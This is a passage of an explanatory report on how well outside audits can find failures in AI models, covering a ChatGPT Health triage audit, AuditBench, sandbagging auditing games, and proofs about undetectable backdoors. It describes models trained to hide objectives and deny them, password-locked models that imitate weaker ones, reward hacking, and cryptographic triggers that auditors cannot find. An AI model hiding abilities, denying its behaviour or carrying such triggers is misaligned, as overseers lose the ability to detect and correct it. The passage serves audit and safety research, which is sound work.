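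### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for health questions, in January 2026. Within seven weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published an outside audit of how urgently it told people to seek care, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). This audit is the closest real counterpart to the health group's project, and its design was much tighter than the ChatGPT test's.

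The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 texts, for 960 replies. In each prompt, they told the system to choose one of four lettered levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct level for each text beforehand, so the researchers could score a reply by comparing its letter with the physicians' letter.

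The most alarming result was that ChatGPT Health understated the urgency in 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (52 percent), telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 replies covered only two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes).

| Emergency | Replies | Too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
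| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (supplementary test) | 128 | 0 |

Including the four supplementary emergencies would have made the headline figure 17 percent. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general, because the scenarios were not a random sample of the emergencies that users describe. The asthma result is solid, however, because the system made the same mistake in 28 of 32 replies, across changes to the patient's race, sex and circumstances. Its explanations also showed how it went wrong. In one, it recognised a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of breathing trouble, then decided that the findings did not prove respiratory failure.

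In borderline cases, where physicians considered two adjacent levels reasonable, adding a reassuring remark from a friend or relative raised the share of replies with a changed recommendation from 3 to 13 percent. The rest of the text stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute the difference to the remark. They found no significant effect of race, but there were too few errors to rule one out. The data were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer missed cases among Black patients to 14 points more.

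The audit also found that ChatGPT Health did not reliably show its banner directing users to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the text gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it added normal laboratory results. Ten of 14 texts about suicidal thoughts never triggered the banner, including most of those in which the patient had a method in mind. The researchers could test this safeguard from outside because users can see the banner, unlike a filter that silently replaces a reply, but they couldn't tell whether the trigger was a separate classifier with a badly placed threshold or something else in the system.

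Critics questioned the format of the prompts, because a patient doesn't normally ask for a letter from A to D, and a model that has to pick one can't add "but go to hospital tonight if it gets worse". *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six frontier models on the same 60 texts in four formats. Rewriting the texts in a patient's own words and letting the models answer freely made the results slightly worse. The models did best when they read the patient's version but still had to choose a category. So the format affects the score, but not in the direction critics of forced choice would expect. The test doesn't show how ChatGPT Health itself would have behaved in ordinary conversation.

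*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* later tested three chatbots on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. With so few cases, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent. Its observed rate is lower than the one in the ChatGPT Health audit, but the product and questions were both different, so this doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the asthma failure. Testing that would require sending the original asthma texts to the current product.

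Both audits of OpenAI's products found failures that occurred often when the auditor asked the right question. The asthma texts produced failures almost every time, as did most of the teenagers' questions that produced any. Neither audit could have found a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies, and neither provides a way to count the faults the auditors didn't think to look for.

### Looking for a planted fault

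Researchers can count what auditors miss only if they already know the model's faults. They usually train an open model to misbehave in a particular way, hide the details from the auditors and see who finds the problem.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2025. Teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective, which the researchers had trained it not to reveal. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found it. Taylor and Bloom point out in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the experiment included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have wrongly reported a fault in one.

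Human auditors are also expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the hidden behaviour. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead, which let them repeat the search thousands of times. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of teaching the model to deny it.

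The planted behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. To plant one, the researchers trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with as many ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. After this training, the models often confessed when asked. The researchers then collected prompts that drew confessions and trained the models to answer them without revealing the behaviour. They trained all the models on examples of good denials and, for half of them, also penalised the original confessions, which made the behaviour harder to uncover.

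The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could write the target's system prompt, send messages and hold long conversations, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

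| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Messages and system prompt | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, with its standard scenarios | Messages and system prompt | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the reply, generating the user's next message, or continuing raw text | Control over the conversation's format | 34.5–35.0% |
| Writing the start of the reply, with a helper model | Control over the conversation's format | 51.6% |
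| Generating the user's next message, with a helper model | Control over the conversation's format | 53.2% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Control over the conversation's format | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Internal activations | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied batch of inputs, sent them all to the target and returned the results together. Without the helper, the investigator used its tools badly. For example, it never tried raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available.

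Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that black-box tools worked best, but an outside auditor couldn't use the best ones on most commercial products. Many frontier models don't let callers write the start of a reply. Making a model generate the user's next message requires inserting the hidden markers that separate speakers, and making it continue raw text requires removing them, but a chat API normally adds those markers itself. The figure closest to text-only access is therefore 35.5 percent, and even that investigator could set the system prompt, which the health group can't.

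The benchmark may still underestimate what text alone can do. None of its 13 sets of tools paired the helper model with ordinary questions, so Sheshadri and colleagues' results can't separate the effect of varied messages from that of the special formats. Much of the gain from the helper may have come from the variety, and a text-only auditor could easily send a large, varied batch of plain user messages.

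The investigator did find some behaviours reliably through ordinary chat. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond appear in many normal replies, so the investigator didn't need to get the model to admit to them. It identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It rarely found the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When a helper generated the user's side of conversations, the model wrote users who mentioned Anthropic, and the investigator followed the clue. It then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

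The health group could face a similar problem. It would soon notice if an assistant gave bad advice about all weekly medicines, but 20,000 questions from ordinary patients would not reveal an assistant that gave bad advice only to users who said they were nurses.

Access to the model's internals did not consistently help the investigator. On models trained with documents and the weaker kind of denial training, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent. On models with the stronger denial training, they lowered it by about four percentage points. The investigator sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from relevant evidence or followed a false lead that the tool had suggested. A better investigator might use the same tools more successfully, so these results are a poor guide to how much internal access would help an expert.

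The ranking of tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Raw text continuation with a helper succeeded in 87 percent of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker denial training, perhaps because this tool led the models to reproduce text similar to those documents. On models trained with demonstrations and the stronger denial training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate across tools was 22 percent.

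### Finding a model that hides its abilities

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability in a test. Developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a dangerous model that imitates a weaker one could reach the public with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners could spot such a model.

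One team prepared five models. Two of them, codenamed Cedar and Oak, performed worse unless given secret passwords. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team, which knew nothing about how the first had made the models, had to decide which ones were underperforming and on which tests. It could compare each model with a weaker one that it knew to be honest.

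For the first 160 person-hours, the investigators could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes on the models' internal activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90 percent for each harmless model but at only 25 percent for Cedar, which they named as the one model fit for deployment. They did flag Oak, after a different prompt raised its score on hacking tasks by eight percentage points.

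Cedar fooled the auditors because the first team had trained it to match the full token probabilities of a smaller Llama model, so it made the mistakes a weaker model would make. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar named the right kinds but miscounted them and answered 8. Nothing in that answer showed that it could have done better. The smaller model reasoned in much the same way and answered 6. With the password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11.

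Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only when the descriptions of its software tools were indented with the usual four spaces. With two spaces, it performed to its full ability. An auditor could read hundreds of Oak's transcripts without suspecting that indentation mattered. A fault in the health assistant could also depend on something the app adds to a question, such as profile data, and an auditor who sent only the question through an API would never trigger it.

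In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored the hidden ability wherever they tried it, which exposed Cedar. They ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking tasks, but later analysis showed that it would have worked there too. Training also improved some of the harmless models, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The investigators finished with two correct verdicts out of five, slightly fewer than expected from tossing a coin.

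In the first phase, the investigators had the weights, could see every system prompt and used probes, so it was not a text-only audit. Their transcript reading and prompting failed despite this access, which is more worrying because an outsider would have less to work with. But their question was harder than the health group's. They had to infer a hidden ability from ordinary-looking mistakes, whereas the health group can see a failure directly in a reply that recommends a double dose.

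Taylor and colleagues caution that they cannot estimate a detection rate from one team of investigators and ten models, five of them simpler models from a practice game. In the practice game, where the team that built the models made little effort to hide anything, transcript reading and prompting mostly worked, although one sandbagging model went undetected. The study provides stronger evidence that a determined developer can build a model that defeats these methods.

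### How an auditor's materials change the score

Petri's scores also depend on what its auditor reads beforehand, and the size of this effect varies from one pair of models to another. Slater and colleagues gave the auditor either nothing extra, a real codebase, or transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related test. Three judge models then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the target cheated on impossible coding tasks.

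| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Each score is an average over about 20 conversations. As a target, Grok 4.5 looks almost entirely honest in one cell of the bottom row and thoroughly dishonest in another, even with the same auditor. Scores also depended on the auditor. With nothing extra, Grok 4.5 as auditor drew more than twice as much cheating from each target as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but with the codebase the two auditors got similar scores.

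Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the codebase. It may have tied the auditor to an existing project, leaving less room to invent a tempting situation. Or it may have made the scenario look more real, and the target may cheat less on work that looks real. The judges rated realism higher with the codebase in the two pairs where cheating fell, by about 1.2 and 1.5 points, which fits the second explanation. But a narrower scenario might also look more realistic, so the ratings don't settle which explanation is right. If the first is right, the auditor became worse at finding a real weakness, whereas if the second is right, it came closer to measuring how the model behaves in use.

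The effect also appeared in a different scenario, which used five tasks from Kissane and colleagues' work on realistic coding audits and a library of codebases instead of a single one. Cheating fell in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer made any difference. When the researchers rescored the same conversations with Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no question, neither effect was statistically significant, probably because a yes-or-no score hides small changes.

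The researchers also had trouble using GPT-5.6 Sol as an auditor. When they asked it to test whether agents would follow harmful instructions, OpenAI's safeguards flagged its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused them, except when it had the codebase. The researchers had to leave it out of the analysis for this behaviour. An outside group that uses a commercial model to write its test prompts can thus run into safety filters on that model as well as on the one it is testing.

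The health group would face the same choices if it gave its auditor model patient leaflets, posts from a medical forum or records of the assistant's earlier mistakes. Each source could change the failure rate even if the assistant stayed the same, so the group might report results for more than one set-up.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults are easier to find than natural ones in some respects and harder in others. For a text-only auditor, the most important difference is probably frequency. Researchers have to confirm that a planted fault exists, so they choose faults that appear often. In the sandbagging game, for example, a model qualified only if its password raised its score on some test by at least ten percentage points in a check with 100 samples. A check of that size could not confirm a fault that affects one reply in 10,000. Success on these benchmarks is therefore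 very weak evidence that auditors can find rare failures.

AuditBench investigators also have an advantage over auditors of commercial products. They know that every model has a planted behaviour, and they aren't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. An auditor of a commercial product doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a false accusation can do harm. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training leaves traces inside a model that may make planted behaviours easier to detect than ones that emerge gradually. Those traces mainly help auditors who can see the model's activations.

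In other respects, natural faults may be easier to find. Nobody trained ChatGPT Health to conceal its mistake about asthma, and its answers included its reasoning. The AuditBench models had been trained to deny their behaviour, and the sandbagging models had been trained to disguise theirs. Taylor and Bloom argue that a real sandbagging model would probably have to reason about when to underperform, which could reveal the sandbagging to someone reading that reasoning. The password-locked models didn't need to reason about this. A text-only auditor would gain little from such reasoning, since the large providers don't return it in raw form.

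The research models are also a narrow sample. AuditBench's main results and both sandbagging models in the final game are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is far weaker than the leading commercial systems of late 2026. The tests leave out the safety filters, hidden system prompts and fallback models that surround a deployed product. AuditBench's 896 runs per set of tools cover only 14 behaviours, and runs on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than 896 independent runs would.

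For these reasons, the benchmark percentages are useful for comparing methods on the same models, but not for predicting how many faults an audit will find in a product. The failures probably generalise to product audits better than the successes do. If investigators with access to the weights and 160 person-hours couldn't recognise a model that imitated a weaker one, an outsider who sees only replies has no good reason to expect to. But finding a planted habit of flattery is little evidence that an audit would find a dosing error that appears only in long conversations in Spanish.

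The health group could get more relevant evidence by planting dosing faults itself in some copies of an open model and mixing them with clean copies. One copy might recommend a double dose only for weekly medicines, another only after the user mentions a doctor's approval, and a third only in the fourth message of a conversation. The people running the search shouldn't know which copies are faulty. If they found 8 of 10 faults, the 95 percent interval for their detection rate would still run from 44 to 97 percent. If they flagged none of 10 clean copies, their false alarm rate could be as high as 26 percent.

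## Can an audit that finds no failure certify that a model is safe?

Suppose the health group collects 20,000 clean replies to questions drawn at random from a very large list. The 3/n rule then puts the failure rate for that list below 0.015 percent. But patients' questions don't come from the list. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that a model can pass such a test and still fail a large share of its users. The proof is a good reason not to certify a model as safe on clean replies alone, but a much weaker one when the auditor chooses prompts adaptively or can test with real users' questions.

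### A fault that testing rarely reaches

Srivastava considers a model that misbehaves only when a prompt has a certain feature, called the trigger. Three numbers describe the problem:

- ε is the probability that a test prompt contains the trigger.
- δ is the probability that a real user's prompt contains it.
- L is the loss gap, meaning how much worse the average reply is when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1.

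One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that engineers test mostly on clear roads and then sell to someone in a snowy region. Similarly, the health assistant's app might attach a patient profile to some questions, while the group sends its questions without one. If the assistant recommends a double dose whenever a question comes with a certain kind of profile, and never otherwise, L is 1.

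Let ε be one in a million and δ be 10 percent. Now compare a safe assistant with a faulty one that gives the same replies except when the trigger is present. The argument has five steps:

1. In real use, the safe assistant never fails and the faulty one fails 10 percent of the time. The gap between them is δL.
2. The chance that m random test prompts all lack the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. For 20,000 prompts, that is 98 percent.
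3. When no prompt contains the trigger, the replies give no clue about which assistant the group is testing.
4. The group has to estimate the failure rate in use anyway. An estimate below 5 percent is at least 5 points too low for the faulty assistant, and an estimate above 5 percent is at least 5 points too high for the safe one.
5. If the two assistants are equally likely, the estimate falls on the wrong side of 5 percent half the time. The average error is therefore at least half of 5 points, multiplied by the 98 percent from step 2.

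In symbols,

expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

which here is 0.025 × 0.98, or about 0.025. This is a cautious minimum. A group that always answered "5 percent" would be off by 5 points with either assistant, and without any evidence to separate the two, no other answer does better on average. After a clean run, most auditors would report a rate near zero. If they had the faulty assistant, a million questions would then produce about 100,000 dangerous replies that nobody expected.

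This is consistent with the 3/n rule, which applies only to the list. The effect comes entirely from the difference between ε and δ. If 10 percent of the test questions had contained the trigger, the group would have encountered it about 2,000 times. To have a 95 percent chance of encountering the trigger at least once, the group would need about three million questions from the original list, or 29 questions copied from real use.

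### When the auditor chooses the prompts

Srivastava describes a trigger against which using each reply to choose the next prompt works no better than random sampling. A hash function gives every possible prompt a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the model misbehaves whenever the number is below ε. Two questions that differ by a comma get unrelated numbers. Whatever the group has learned, its next new prompt hits the trigger with probability ε, so m prompts find it with probability at most mε, or 2 percent in the example.

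However, this trigger is just as rare among real users' questions. On average, the faulty assistant now fails only one user in a million, which shrinks the gap between the two assistants from δL to εL. The bound becomes

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

or about 0.00000025, which is 100,000 times smaller than before. A different ε wouldn't change much, because for 20,000 prompts this formula never exceeds 1/(16m), or about three in a million. The 3/n rule already allows for a failure rate nearly 50 times higher. The theorem does show that clever prompting can't always beat random sampling. It doesn't show that a clever auditor would miss a fault that affects a tenth of users.

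Srivastava recovers the large gap by using a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute forwards but which only the holder of a secret can reverse. Every question arrives with two long codes attached, and the assistant misbehaves if applying the function to the second code gives the first. The app holds the secret and attaches matching codes to every real question, so δ is 1. An auditor who invents two 100-bit codes has about one chance in 10³⁰ of a match.

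The proof assumes that such functions exist, which is standard in cryptography but unproven. It also assumes that the auditor can't run the function. Srivastava points out that an auditor who could run it forwards would defeat the scheme immediately by picking any second code and calculating the first from it.

Against an auditor who sees only text, a long password would work as well as the function. Either way, someone has to put a secret into real users' prompts and keep it out of the auditor's, so the construction models a rigged product rather than an accidental fault. It also has an obvious weakness. The group would trigger the fault with the first question it typed into the app, because the app attaches matching codes to every question.

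### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Testing through the app wouldn't help against an older kind of backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then sells applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the model always approves their loans.

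The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a checker to the model that treats part of each application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's decision. Otherwise the model works as it did before. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the secret key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Reading the model's code or studying genuine examples of altered applications doesn't help anyone find such an input.

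A text-only audit would therefore give the same results for both models, however skilfully the auditor searched. An auditor who doesn't trust the company that trained a model therefore can't certify that no prompt can make it fail. The possibility of a backdoor matters less for a claim about average failure rates, because ordinary applicants would practically never produce a valid signature by accident. Likewise, a signature backdoor in the health assistant would endanger only the patients whom someone with the key targeted.

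Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that stays hidden from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Their proof covers certain simple networks with one hidden layer, which are very different from language models. Anyone who sees one triggered input can also use it to trigger the backdoor on other inputs. Other researchers have since built cryptographic checks into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind language models.

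Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, rules out one way of planting a backdoor this strong. Suppose an attacker can't edit the weights and can only add labelled examples to the training data. The backdoor then works only if the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, in which case a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way.

Kaneko's tests on four open models fit the proof. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's models classified 86 to 94 percent of new inputs correctly, and the defender's models classified 85 to 93 percent correctly. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both did no better than guessing. This is reassuring about outsiders who tamper with training data, but not about the developer, who can still edit the weights. It also doesn't help the health group directly, because Kaneko's defender has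 the weights and a supply of labelled triggers.

### How far the worst case applies

Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case models and that the bounds don't imply that ordinary training produces similar ones. Natural faults often affect groups of related prompts. ChatGPT Health, for example, understated the urgency of the same asthma attack in 28 of 32 variants. An auditor who finds one failure can therefore look for more in related prompts.

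In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) trained two open models to memorise invented 16-character secrets and refuse to reveal them. For each secret, they built 4,096 prompts by combining roles, requests, output formats and kinds of pressure. They ran every prompt, so they knew which ones caused a leak. In 30 of the 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model, the model revealed the secret on at least one prompt.

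| Method of choosing 256 of the 4,096 prompts | Leaking prompts found | Leaking combinations missed entirely |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6% | 41% |
| Favouring wording that has already caused leaks | 28% | 43% |

The guided method found over four times as many leaking prompts but was no better at discovering that a combination leaked at all. It had nothing to guide it until it found a first leak. Thirteen of the 30 combinations leaked on seven prompts or fewer.

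A search guided by partial progress may do better. In a separate test with 423 combinations, Feng and Stiller scored each reply by how much of the secret it contained, and the share of secrets their search failed to recover fell from 82 percent after 16 queries to 51 percent after 256. An outside auditor couldn't calculate that score without knowing the secret, but the health group's graded judge scores could serve a similar purpose. The leaks were also planted in models trained to refuse, so natural dosing errors may be easier to find.

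Srivastava's comparison with white-box auditors has a more basic problem. The white-box auditor uses a probe that signals when the trigger is active inside the model. According to the paper, the auditor can estimate the failure rate in use to within r, with a probability of error of at most η, from

m = (18 / γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

samples, where γ measures the quality of the probe and equals 1 if it is perfect. For a margin of 2.5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, that is about 158,000 real prompts and as many test prompts.

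But Srivastava allows only the auditor who sees the weights to sample real users' prompts. If the text-only auditor could send the same prompts to the product and judge the replies, about 3,000 replies would give the same margin and confidence by Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses. The figure of 158,000 is a cautious upper limit, so it doesn't mean that seeing the weights makes the job harder. The theorem still can't show how much the weights help, because the real prompts alone would solve the problem.

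Even full access to a model doesn't make certification easy. Feng and Stiller prove that it is co-NP-complete to confirm that no prompt in a large set causes a leak, even with a complete description of the model and no randomness in its replies. An auditor can quickly verify that a given prompt causes a leak, but no known method can efficiently confirm the absence of leaks for every model.

The proof allows exceptions. Some simplified network designs permit an efficient check. A developer can also add a trusted output filter that substitutes a fixed safe reply for any reply the judge would flag. The assistant then can't break the rule as the judge applies it, but the judge may still miss dangerous advice.

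### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. They want auditors to see the model's internals and "outside-the-box" information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing company ORCAA, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on the blog mathbabe, answering their five criticisms one by one.

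| Criticism by Casper and colleagues | Reply by O'Neil |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. | Her audits use all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people. |
| Auditors can't study components, such as safety filters, separately. | True, but an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. |
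| Results can mislead, because a system can pass a discrimination test and still reason in a biased way. | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests. |
| Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable. | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense. |
| The results give little help with fixing a fault. | True, but repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who also did them would have a conflict of interest. |

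O'Neil concedes three of the five points but denies that they matter, because she means something different by an audit. In her audits, a system has already made decisions about people, and the auditor checks whether some groups fared worse than others. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with general-purpose models, which may not be on sale yet and can be used in ways nobody has tried. They want to know about jailbreaks, backdoors and dangerous abilities that might never appear in past records.

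The two sides also mean different things by "black box". O'Neil gets records of real use from companies, sometimes because a regulator insists. In Srivastava's terms, O'Neil's test prompts come from the same source as the real ones, so ε equals δ and the large gap disappears. Casper and colleagues count deployment details as outside-the-box information, a category that would probably include such records. The health group doesn't have these records, so O'Neil's reply defends a kind of audit that the group can't carry out.

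Casper and colleagues are right that black-box tests can't rule out failures on untried prompts, but they are more optimistic about white-box analysis than the evidence allows. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample conversations. They admit that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models this thoroughly. In AuditBench, covered in the previous section, white-box tools didn't consistently help the investigator.

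In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho provide experimental evidence that how much access helps depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. They trained small networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each one could see and how many queries it could make. When the task was to measure how differently a classifier treated two groups, which is close to O'Neil's work, extra queries usually helped much more than seeing the internal layers. When the task was to detect a developer who secretly reported the model's answer to a different question, an auditor that saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance however many queries it made, but it improved once it could see inside the model.

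Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is chance. A detector trained on 100 replies with access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one trained on 3,000 replies without such access. But when detectors with full access were tested on kinds of lies absent from their training data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. So even access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee that an auditor will detect a fault nobody anticipated.

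Other writers take positions in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides direct evidence of how the actual system behaves. Le Merrer and colleagues accept many of the criticisms but point out that auditors usually have no choice but to work with black-box access. More recently, *Frontier AI Auditing* defined the audit of a leading AI company as one based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that definition, the health group's product testing does not count as an audit of the company that makes the product.

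Both sides of the original dispute worry about false reassurance. Casper and colleagues warn that a poor audit can give a system undeserved trust and reduce further scrutiny. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026), O'Neil also discusses audits that create a false sense of security. A certificate that simply described the health assistant as "safe" would carry this risk, even if the audit found no failures.

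### What a bounded certificate contains

A valid certificate is narrower than "this model is safe" and includes everything a reader needs to understand its limits. The health group could base one on the 5,000 questions it drew at random from its list.

| Item | Example entry | What the certificate doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt distribution | 5,000 random draws from a published list of English questions, one reply each | Other languages, long conversations, questions unlike those on the list |
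| Failure definition | A reply that tells a user to take a double dose after missing one, against the medicine's instructions | Other bad advice, such as skipping a dose the patient needs |
| Judge error | The judge flagged no replies in the audit, and caught 90 of 100 known failures in a separate test | Failures subtler than the 100 known ones |
| Date | November 9 to 13, 2026 | Later updates to the model, filters or app |
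| Configuration | The web app with default settings, on new free accounts in Britain | The API, paid accounts, other countries |
| Confidence level | 95 percent, allowing for both sampling and the judge's misses | Certainty |

The definition of failure needs to be chosen as carefully as the statistics. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a method for measuring unfairness in black-box models, warns that a model can satisfy the chosen measure and still cause substantial harm that the measure misses. An assistant that told every patient to skip the missed dose would pass the health group's test with no failures, and some of those patients could become seriously ill.

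Small configuration details can also change an audit's result. When Feng and Stiller ran their prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time, one of the 48 combinations changed from safe to unsafe. When they repeated the single-prompt run under the same conditions, they got exactly the same replies. An outside auditor can't control how a provider batches requests, so a certificate can only cover the service as it ran during the week of the audit.

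The judge's misses raise the bound above the 0.06 percent that 5,000 clean replies would otherwise give. This judge caught 90 of 100 known failures, and a test of that size can't exclude a true catch rate as low as 82 percent. To keep the overall confidence at 95 percent, the group can allow a 2.5 percent chance of error for the judge's catch rate and another 2.5 percent for the sample of questions. The second allowance replaces 3/n with about 3.7/n, and the bound becomes

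3.7 / (5,000 × 0.82) ≈ 0.0009

or 0.09 percent. The group could then certify, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one reply in 1,000 to questions from this list broke the rule on that app during that week.

To certify the assistant for real use, the group would also need to know how much the list differs from the questions patients actually ask. Let τ be the largest possible difference between any category's share of the list and its share of patients' questions. Srivastava shows that using a substitute for real prompts can shift the estimated risk by up to τL. If the group knew that τ was no more than 2 percent, the bound for real use would be 0.09 plus 2, or about 2.1 percent. Collecting more replies could remove only the 0.09. To reduce the rest, the group would need records of what patients ask, which are held by the company that runs the assistant.

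## What access do auditors get, and what do the rules require?

Outside auditors in late 2026 either test a model at the provider's invitation or buy ordinary access, as the group testing the health assistant does. Invited auditors may see unreleased versions or raw reasoning on negotiated terms. Those who buy access need no permission to start, but the provider can slow them down or close their accounts, and it rarely has to tell them more than it tells any other customer.

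### Testing as an ordinary customer

Safety testing can breach a provider's terms of service. The terms commonly ban attempts to bypass safeguards, which can include searching for prompts that make the model fail, even if the auditor plans to report every failure. The provider may then suspend the account or, in principle, take legal action. Plain questions about missed doses of medication are unlikely to cause trouble. Testing whether a model gives advice on biological weapons is riskier for the auditor, because the prompts look exactly like an attacker's.

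Rate limits matter more to the health group. The group could collect 20,000 replies in under seven hours through an API that accepts 50 requests a minute, but would need 200 days with one account on the assistant's app if it allows 100 messages a day per account. Using 20 accounts would cut that to ten days, but terms of service often also forbid getting around usage limits.

A suspension does less damage to a random sample than to a search, because the 3/n bound still holds for the replies already collected. In a search, the harshest prompts are the most likely to trigger a suspension, so the audit may end just as it gets close to finding a failure.

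*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that providers make two commitments to protect people who test in good faith. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or nonprofits vouch for them, or by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by proposing standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to send reports to every company a flaw affects.

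That last proposal would suit the health group, since a dosing error in one model may affect many products. But a promise binds only the company that makes it, so if one company supplies the model and another runs the assistant, the group would need a promise from each.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Some companies have already promised not to retaliate against certain evaluators by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with obligations under the AI Act. Its rules on outside evaluators are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

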